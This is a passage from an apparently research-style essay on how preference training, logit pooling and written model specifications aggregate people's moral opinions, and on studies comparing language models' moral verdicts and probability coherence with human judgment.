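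Lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the split among raters. In the same example with β = 0.1, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.63, which is still above one half even though the raters' share is 0.40. With a uniform reference it would fall to 0.02. Developers could find a β that gave exactly 0.40 for this question, but it would give the wrong result for others. Removing the penalty doesn't help, because a model that only maximizes reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if just 51 percent of raters prefer it.

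Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The ideal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^reward, which matches the raters' shares exactly if the Bradley–Terry–Luce model is right. Applying the bonus to every answer would also spread probability over nonsense, so in practice they apply it only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model.

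They tested it on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, they measured the divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's. At β = 1, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, so a large mismatch remained.

The effect may be smaller for one-word moral answers. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's relative probabilities for two answers were usually close to 0 or 1. They suspect that differences in length were partly responsible, since a long answer's probability is a product of many factors. "Yes" and "No" have the same length, though a reference model can still give one a much higher probability than the other.

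### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, a single reward model no longer reproduces shares even at β = 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if raters see every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

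In a hypothetical example, raters compare three replies to a question about angling. Sixty percent rank "It is wrong" first, "People disagree" second and "It is not wrong" last. The other 40 percent rank "People disagree" first, "It is not wrong" second and "It is wrong" last.

| | Share preferring it to the first reply | To the second | To the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is wrong" | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
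| "People disagree" | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| "It is not wrong" | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

"People disagree" gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of raters prefer "It is wrong" to either alternative. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the fitted rewards give "People disagree" a probability of 0.95. Without comparisons involving "It is not wrong", which is nobody's favorite, "It is wrong" would have received the highest reward. The result depends on which alternatives are included, as it does in geometric pooling over worlds.

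Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast the Borda count with averaging people's rewards. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who need the grant need it badly, so telling everyone about it has the higher average value, but a model trained on customers' comparisons learns to leave it out. The two methods give the same ranking if people's rewards vary in the same random way for every answer. This assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes, but less so for moral disagreement, which is much greater on some answers than on others.

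They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many comparisons there are. Developers who have only this kind of data therefore cannot rely on averaging rewards to produce a geometric pool. They would need to know who made each comparison and how strongly that person felt, and people can exaggerate when asked how strongly they feel.

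A partial remedy is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a mixture of comparisons, some rewarding helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its range of scores, that rate fell to 13 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This method gives something like a veto to whoever likes an answer least, so it is closer to geometric pooling than to a vote.

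*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of methods that learn collective decision rules, lists three failures to expect from Borda-like training. Averaging can dilute a large group's strong preferences, it can erase rare but important ones, and raters who understand the rule can manipulate it through their labels.

### Adding the outputs of several models

Developers can also pool whole models. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026), Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo point out that adding models' logits amounts to geometric pooling. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, so averaging logits and converting back to probabilities gives the rescaled geometric average of the models' probabilities. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, averaging their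 logits gives 0.6. Adding the logits without dividing by two gives 0.69, which is the result of multiplicative pooling.

For longer answers, this method pools probabilities token by token rather than over the whole answer. It rescales them after every token, so the result can differ from a geometric pool over complete answers, which rescales only once.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any set of probabilities without zeros is a geometric pool of as many different members as we like, with any weights, as long as at least two of the weights are not zero. We can pick all the members but one almost freely and then solve for the last. So being able to write a model's answers as a geometric pool is no evidence that the members correspond to real people or to anything inside the network.

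### Can pooling make everyone better off?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo also ask when every member of a pool would gain from joining it. They treat a member's probabilities as describing what that member wants, and define the member's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the member assigns to that outcome. A member gains if their average welfare is higher when outcomes are drawn from the pool's probabilities than when they are drawn from the member's own.

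With two outcomes, the gain is

(pool's probability of "yes" − member's probability) × ln(member's odds of "yes")

The pooled probability lies between the members' highest and lowest probabilities, and at least one member always loses unless they all agree. If two members have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the geometric pool is 0.79, so the first loses 0.25 and the second gains 0.08. If they have 0.9 and 0.2, the pool is 0.6 and both lose.

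Linear pooling also cannot benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different opinions makes the pool more uncertain than its members are on average, and this measure penalizes uncertainty. With three or more outcomes, however, a geometric pool can benefit every member.

| | Slightly wrong | Seriously wrong | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sam | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
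| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Geometric pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Ruth and Sam both gain 0.04 from the geometric pool and lose 0.09 from the linear one. They agree on the most likely verdict but have different doubts about it, and geometric pooling shrinks doubts that only one of them has. But Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain.

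For two outcomes, the result counts equally against both pooling rules. It also compares the pool with each member getting their own way, which is impossible for a group that disagrees. When the members' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the first member loses 0.66 from the pool but would lose 1.54 if the second decided alone, and the second would also prefer the pool to being overruled. The result therefore does not show that models should avoid yes-or-no moral questions or that linear pooling is unfair.

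The measure of welfare is hard to accept for moral credences. It implies that a person with credence 0.6 that angling is wrong is better off if the group becomes certain of it (a score of −0.51) than if the group's credence is also 0.6 (−0.67). But someone with real doubts should not welcome the group's certainty. The usual way to apply a logarithmic score does the reverse, using the person's own credences to calculate how accurate they should expect the group's to be. Everyone then expects their own credences to do best, so no pool that differs from them can count as an improvement, whatever the number of outcomes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo's measure makes more sense for parts of a network that push towards particular outputs, which is what they designed it for.

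The benefit also depends on how we frame the question. If we ask Ruth and Sam only whether angling is slightly wrong, both say 0.90, the pool is 0.90, and nobody gains anything.

### Training towards a written specification

Developers also decide for themselves how a model should behave, write it down and train the model to comply, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, bases the guidance on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care.

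We can treat the developer as one more member of the pool. If the public's pool gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the developer wants 0.01 with a weight of 0.8, the geometric pool gives "yes" a probability of 0.04. As the developer's weight approaches 1, the rule approaches dictatorship. Under geometric pooling, a developer without a large weight can have much the same effect by attaching an enormous penalty to answers it wants to rule out.

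The Model Spec's division of authority partly fits this picture. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Companies that build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits those companies set. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the document is still the only source of instructions at the highest level, but users can explicitly override user-level principles.

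The public does have some influence. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it made some changes where they did not. In pooling terms, though, the people surveyed only advised the member with most of the weight, since OpenAI decided which changes to adopt.

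A specification doesn't fully determine what a model does. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall Model Spec compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said after the October update that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods. A list of five values also doesn't settle whether angling is wrong. Where the specification gives no answer, the opinions that the model absorbed from its training text and its raters can still affect its verdict.

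A dictator with coherent opinions about every claim would make the model coherent, but a developer who dominates only some questions can make it incoherent. For example, if a specification prohibited models from condemning lawful hobbies, training on it might reduce a model's probability for "Angling for sport is wrong" to 0.1 but leave the premise and the conditional at 0.8 each, because neither condemns a hobby. Given those two probabilities, coherence would require at least 0.6 for the conclusion.

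## How closely model probabilities match the spread of human moral judgment

If a model is a linear pool of a population's opinions and weights everyone equally, it should answer "wrong" about as often as people in that population do. If preference training has sharpened the pool, the model should give the majority verdict more often than people do. If some people's opinions get extra weight, the model should match those people better than others, and its errors should mostly go in one direction.

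The table shows each prediction for four acts, assuming people give firm verdicts. The sharpened pool raises the odds to the tenth power, as idealized preference training does when β is 0.1. The skewed pool counts each "wrong" verdict twice.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who say "wrong" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
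| Sharpened pool | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Skewed pool | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

All three pools come close to the human share when nearly everyone agrees, so contested acts are the best test.

### Reddit dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models train on Reddit and might have memorized the forum's verdicts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2 percent) that GPT-4o-mini failed to identify as coming from the forum in all three tries. These dilemmas had 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each. Each judgment gave a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a reason.

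They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The gap is the absolute difference between the share of people who called the behavior acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did.

| Model | Average gap at temperature 0 | Average gap at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
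| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5-72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Panel of models | 0.29 | 0.22 |

These gaps are large. The dilemmas range fairly evenly from even splits to unanimity, so a program that always gave the commenters' majority verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25. A program that tossed a coin would have the same average gap, but would do best on the most divided dilemmas. The models, like the majority verdict, did worst on those dilemmas. They matched people well when over 90 percent of commenters agreed, but the GPT models' gap rose to about 0.34 when commenters were almost evenly split. Chance explains little of this, since with 32 answers, a model whose probability exactly equaled the commenters' share would have a gap of about 0.07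 on such dilemmas.

Sharpening explains only part of the gap. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so its average gap would be about 0.25 if it always sided with the majority, but every model's gap was larger. GPT-4o-mini's 0.34 means it took the less popular side on at least 9 percent of the dilemmas. On the most divided ones, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable", which suggests skewed weights as well. Some of the difference may also come from the rewriting, since the commenters had read the original posts.

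Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender didn't help. The panel, which took each answer from one of the models, did best. It is a linear pool of the models, so apart from sampling error, its gap can't exceed the average of its members' gaps, which was 0.29. It can be smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as autonomy and compassion. The ten most common values made up 82 percent of the values mentioned by the models, but only 35 percent of those mentioned by people.

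The researchers then gave the model a few values to use for each answer, drawn at random according to how often people cited them on that topic. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08. One samples from a linear pool by picking a perspective at random and answering from it, so a sharpened model can behave like a linear pool if the variety comes from the prompt. For low-consensus dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. With 32 answers per dilemma, chance alone should produce a larger gap than that, so the figure looks too low unless those dilemmas had many more judgments than average.

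Because the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, most models' shares should be close to their token probabilities. The exceptions are o1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer. Small samples hide differences near 0 and 1. For example, a model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.97 will produce 32 identical answers 38 percent of the time.

### When people split evenly

When models give social advice, their repeated answers also vary too little compared with people's. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 scenarios with two possible actions each and asked ten people per scenario which action was better. They then put each scenario to 25 models 20 times at a temperature of 1, instructing them to commit to one action. When people split five to five, on average over 91 percent of a model's answers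 favored the same action. If each answer were chosen by coin toss, the average would be 59 percent.

When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, at least 83 percent of the answers agreed on average, compared with 62 percent for ten coin tosses. If each model had merely exaggerated a slight lean of its own, different models should often have disagreed. Because they agree so much, pooling these models would restore little of the missing variety.

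However, if 70 percent of the public prefers an action, a panel of ten people will still split evenly about one time in ten, so some of these scenarios were less divided than they looked. The small panel size can't explain why some leading models went against a strong human consensus in 15 to 20 percent of cases, and neither can sharpening, which never reverses a majority.

Asking models about the same Reddit dilemmas repeatedly produces similar results. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek V3 gave the same verdict every time on 86.6 percent of 2,939 dilemmas, and another of the four models tested did so on 96.1 percent.

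A model can also give intermediate probabilities about as often as people are divided, but on different dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In 60 percent of the dilemmas, between 30 and 70 percent of people chose to break the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models gave that choice a probability in the same range in at most 20 percent of the dilemmas. Two older, smaller models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, did so in 50 to 65 percent, close to the human figure. But when the researchers sorted the dilemmas by whether people favored breaking the rule, opposed it or were divided, these two models matched the human category only 30 to 35 percent of the time, no better than random guessing.

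### The same verdict for different reasons

Many studies compare a model only with the majority verdict, which gives little information about how well it matches the spread of human judgment. If people split 70 to 30, a linear pool matches the majority 70 percent of the time and a fully sharpened pool matches it every time, so sharpening raises the score on this kind of test.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared reasons as well as verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They selected 500 short items from an existing ethics benchmark, and three of five annotators judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items. The annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time, so even a linear pool would have scored well on these items.

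The reasons people and models gave matched much less. For everyday wrongs, annotators and models chose their reasons from ten principles, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number either side chose. Overlap averaged 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models.

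In one item, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth "because I stole this car". The annotators and the models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model called it morally wrong. A model can therefore match people on a conclusion but not on the premises, which are also on the agenda.

With only three annotators, the share who call an act wrong can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 40 percent of a population think an act is wrong, at least two of three randomly chosen members will think so 35 percent of the time. The annotators also had similar Central European backgrounds.

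### Whose judgments get more weight

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) provides direct evidence of skewed weights, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Most models put more weight than a representative sample of US adults did on the concerns that liberals stress, and less on those that conservatives stress. More capable models deviated further from the sample. Differences between companies' models suggest that later training is responsible, but the study couldn't establish this, and it used only one human sample.

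Other biases are harder to explain by reweighting people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes the findings of Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. People tend to prefer doing nothing to acting, and the models exaggerated this preference. A pool could do the same by giving extra weight to the people who most prefer inaction. But the models' advice also depended on whether a question was worded for a "yes" or a "no" answer, and this wording had no systematic effect on people. A pool with fixed weights can't create a bias that none of its members have, though a pool whose weights change with the question can.

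*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. A gap between model probabilities and human judgments measured with a single format may therefore partly reflect that format.

### Before and after preference training

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) also predicts, from the training formula, that preference training causes the sharpening. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model with its trained version. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this for three pairs of models in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 questions from a 2019 US survey about economic issues. They collected 100 free-text answers per question, which another model sorted into the survey's four options. They also asked the models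 to state the percentages directly.

The table gives the average distance from the survey results, where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences across the four options. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.271.

| Model | Base, sampled | Trained, sampled | Base, stated | Trained, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
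| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Sampled answers moved much further from the public's after training, even though the researchers sampled the trained models at a temperature of 1.5, which should have added variety. Yet two of the three trained models were better than their base versions at stating the percentages. So these models still contain information about how much people disagree, but their own answers don't reflect it. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that Santurkar and others had already found in 2023 that base models were closer to public opinion.

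The base models are far from perfect linear pools, since they do barely better than equal probabilities on this measure. They also understated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, putting them at about 70 percent of their real size. The trained models roughly doubled those differences.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the individual choices of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Base models almost always did better than their post-trained versions, and in the Qwen family the difference grew with newer generations. The post-trained models' most probable answers also matched fewer of the participants' choices. Sharpening alone would leave those answers unchanged, so post-training also changes which answer is most probable.

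The effect varies with the survey and the kind of training. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), later training brought OLMo-2-7B closer to answers from the World Values Survey but further from two other sets of survey answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers predict disagreement worse than models trained on human feedback.

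### Training on everyone's answers

Developers often reduce several people's labels to the majority label before training. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this forces a model to be confident about ambiguous cases, and recommends training on the full distribution of labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes a similar argument about preference training.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) put this into practice in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including surveys in which people answer the same question differently, and trained base models on the individual answers. They used the same cross-entropy penalty as in pretraining, so the training target is also a linear pool.

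One test asked models to predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from some of that person's other answers. These are the results for Gemma-3-12b:

| Version | Average penalty | Equivalent probability for the person's real answer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.50 | 0.22 | 42.1% |
| Standard instruction tuning | 4.10 | 0.017 | 40.4% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 1.36 | 0.26 | 42.6% |

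The instruction-tuned model was right almost as often as the others but far too confident, which is what sharpening would cause. For Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning raised the penalty only from 1.57 to 1.76. Sorensen and colleagues therefore show that training after the base stage need not cause sharpening.

Even a perfect match with people's answers wouldn't show that a model pools their credences. The moral datasets of Russo, Taubenfeld and Machidon record what people chose but not how sure they were. A model could match the share of people who gave each answer by pooling credences, by pooling verdicts, or by learning a single estimate of how controversial each act is.

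### Pooling several models' moral scores

Researchers can also choose a pooling rule explicitly and apply it to models' judgments instead of people's. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, had four models score 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under each of five moral theories, such as utilitarianism.

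The method assumes that each act is either acceptable or not under a given theory, and that each model's scores follow one bell curve for acceptable acts and another for unacceptable ones, both cut off at 0 and 1. A program starts with rough guesses for the curves and calculates the probability that each act is acceptable. It then uses those probabilities to improve the curves, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

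A model has more influence when its two curves are further apart. With the fitted curves, a score of 0.5 from GPT-3.5 multiplies the odds that an act is acceptable by 2.7, because GPT-3.5 usually scores unacceptable acts much lower. The same score from Llama-2-13B multiplies them by only 1.1.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that gave every act a random score of 0 or 1. Under plain averaging, the collective verdicts matched the fake model better than they matched any real model on all five theories. On deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, the fake model's agreement score was 81 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 77 to 58. Under the new method, the real models' scores changed by less than 0.1 point.

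The random rater dominated the average because the real models' scores were mostly near the middle. If four models average 0.55, adding a 0 lowers the average to 0.44 and adding a 1 raises it to 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the random rater's score determines the verdict whenever the other four average between 0.375 and 0.625. Equal weights in a linear pool don't give members equal influence over verdicts, because members with extreme opinions move the average further.

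The new method multiplies the evidence from each model's score, as multiplicative pooling does, rather than taking a weighted average of the scores. Its collective probabilities will therefore be too extreme if the models share errors, which they probably do because they learned from much the same text. The method also violates event-wise independence. The program fits the curves to all the dilemmas together, so a model's scores on other acts affect how much its score on a given act counts.

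In a check on 400 dilemmas, the collective verdicts matched people's verdicts 56 percent of the time for deontology and 61 percent for utilitarianism. Where people thought the answer was clearest, the figures were 68 and 78 percent. The method rates a model's reliability by how well its scores fit the pattern of the other models' scores, so if most of them share a mistake, a model that avoids it will look unreliable.

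## Whether a model's probabilities fit together across related questions

A model can match the share of people who call an act wrong and still give answers that contradict one another. We can check for contradictions without a survey by comparing the model's answers with each other. The table lists five tests and shows which pools of coherent people would pass each one. "Fail" means the pool fails for at least some opinions its members could have.

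| Test | Linear pool, fixed weights | Geometric pool, fixed list of worlds | Geometric pool, one question at a time | Linear pool, weights that follow the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Exhaustive options, asked about separately, sum to 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question give a claim the same probability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
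| Splitting one option in two leaves the others unchanged | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The answer after shared evidence is the one Bayes' rule gives from the earlier answers | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A geometric pool passes all five tests if it always uses the same full list of worlds. But a model may treat the options in each question as the only worlds. Its answer then depends on how the question divides the possibilities, as when Ruth and Sam's credence that they must report the tax fraud rose from 0.5 to 0.556. If they pooled geometrically over three separate yes-or-no questions, their credences in "obligatory", "merely permitted" and "wrong" would sum to 0.93 rather than 1.

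A linear pool fails the last test if its members update separately and keep their old weights. It passes if the evidence shifts the weights by Bayes' rule and the wording of the question doesn't affect them.

A single coherent person would pass every test, so passing is no evidence that a model is a pool. Each failure, however, rules out the kinds of pool that would have passed that test.

### Three labels and ten questions

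Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran the first three tests on Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model released in August 2026, and on Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text.

In 100 of the 160 items, the systems had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, they had to decide whether passages from medical research support the answer yes, no or maybe to a research question. None of the items was about morality. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked one multiple-choice question per item, for a total of ten questions. Across all items, this gave 480 pairs of a claim and its negation. They read Qwen's probabilities both from its first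 answer token and from the numbers it stated.

| | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim plus negation: average distance from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Claim plus negation: average total | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 4 | 47 | 31 |
| Three labels asked about separately: average total | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
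| Average gap between yes-or-no and multiple choice | 0.131 | Not measured | 0.091 |

Random variation explains little of this. Jev's answers changed slightly when Li and colleagues repeated a question, but that much variation would make a coherent system miss by only 0.013. The figure for Qwen's first token was 0.006.

Qwen's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation missed a total of 1 by more than 0.1 in 12 percent of pairs, compared with 19 percent for Jev's, but Qwen's misses were larger. This is partly because Qwen used few different numbers, and 70 percent of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. A model that used only these two numbers would get a total of exactly 1 if it gave one to a claim and the other to its negation, and would miss by 0.9 if it gave both the same number.

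Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent probabilities of "yes" must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for their negations. Qwen's first-token probabilities averaged 0.24 for single labels, 0.50 for negations with "not", and 0.43 for negations in the form "either this or that". They were too low in all three forms and furthest below the coherent average in the "either this or that" form, so the word "not" wasn't the main problem.

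Differences in scale don't fully explain the gap between formats. After Li and colleagues rescaled the yes-or-no probabilities so that the three labels summed to 1, the gap to multiple choice was still 0.085 for Qwen and 0.096 for Jev.

These results rule out a linear pool with fixed weights as a description of either system's answers. Geometric pooling one question at a time could explain the gap between formats, but it would pass the first test. Weights that change with the prompt could in principle explain everything in the table. However, the two questions in a pair shared a long passage and a paragraph of definitions and differed by only one word. That word is little evidence of what kind of author is answering, so the weights should hardly change.

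### Stated probabilities in newer models

The strongest recent models do much better when they reason and then state a number. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability. In some items, the model reads about a news source's past reports, several of which were wrong. In separate conversations, it then states how likely a new claim is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. The answers should satisfy

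P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim if careful) + P(careless) × P(claim if careless)

Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that appear only in some wordings from those that persist across them.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
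| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The last column gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average. The persistent gaps of Claude Opus, Grok and GLM could be due to chance. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly change direction when the wording changes, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of GLM's incoherence and little of Gemini's.

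When the prompt supplied all the numbers for a simple calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were much larger, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, when the prompt described the evidence only in words, such as "usually", and the claim had several parts. Moral questions rarely come with numbers, so they are more like these harder items. All seven models did well almost everywhere on the simpler check that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.

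Averaging people's answers can also violate the law of total probability. In Pennock and Wellman's earlier example of averaging conditional credences, the two people's overall credences in claim B are 0.56 and 0.70, which average 0.63. Averaging their answers to each question and putting those averages into the law's formula instead gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525. The gap between 0.63 and 0.525 is 0.43 in log-odds, which is larger than any model's average gap. A model that averaged people's answers to each question with fixed weights could therefore be less coherent than these models, even if everyone it averaged was coherent.

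Models are less coherent in everyday scenarios with no stated odds. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chances of success and of failure in 60 such scenarios. The two should sum to 100 percent. The average total ranged from 92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 117 for GLM-4.7-flash, and was above 100 for 14 models. When the prompt stated the odds, all the models repeated them correctly.

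Most of these models give totals above 100, which means they overstate at least one of two opposite outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but the total would be the same if the two answers were swapped, so it can't distinguish optimism from a tendency to give high numbers.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared base models with versions that had further training. This training lowered the total in all five Qwen pairs, for example from 116 to 102 for Qwen3-8B. It raised the total in all four Llama pairs, for example from 97 to 112 for Llama-3.1-70B, although many of that base model's answers were unusable. The effect of further training on coherence therefore varies between models.

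Cho and Koshiyama ran two further checks on five models. The models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in at most 10 percent of cases. But when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger step by step, their probabilities moved the wrong way in 27 to 47 percent of cases.

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions that people had answered before the 2020 US election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio. For each state, Biden's and Donald Trump's chances should sum to 1. GPT-5's sums were off by an average of 0.00004, and people's by 0.248.

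GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to very nearly 1, but it could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave the second candidate's chance of winning a state, it could therefore subtract its answer for the first from 1. In later questions about pairs of states, 18.8 percent of its judgments gave "A and B" a higher probability than A or B alone, compared with 58.5 percent for people. GPT-5 is clearly more coherent than people on this task, but we can't tell from the near-perfect totals what it would do in separate conversations.

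Older models did worse. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found systematic incoherence in GPT-4's probabilities. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that GPT-4's repeated answers varied most for middling probabilities, as people's do. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked GPT-4o for the probabilities of 100 uncertain claims and their negations. Each pair should total 100 percent, but 59 percent of the totals were off by more than 10 percentage points. When the model reasoned first, 56 percent were.

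Exact coherence is too strict a standard. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probabilities for single claims with conditional ones. At most 0.21 percent of pairs were exactly coherent, but small adjustments were usually enough to make the others coherent. The size and direction of the errors are therefore more informative than their number.

### Moral questions and their opposites

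In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) came closest to testing a moral claim and its negation. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a poor repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun asked each question 30 times and added the two rates of agreement.

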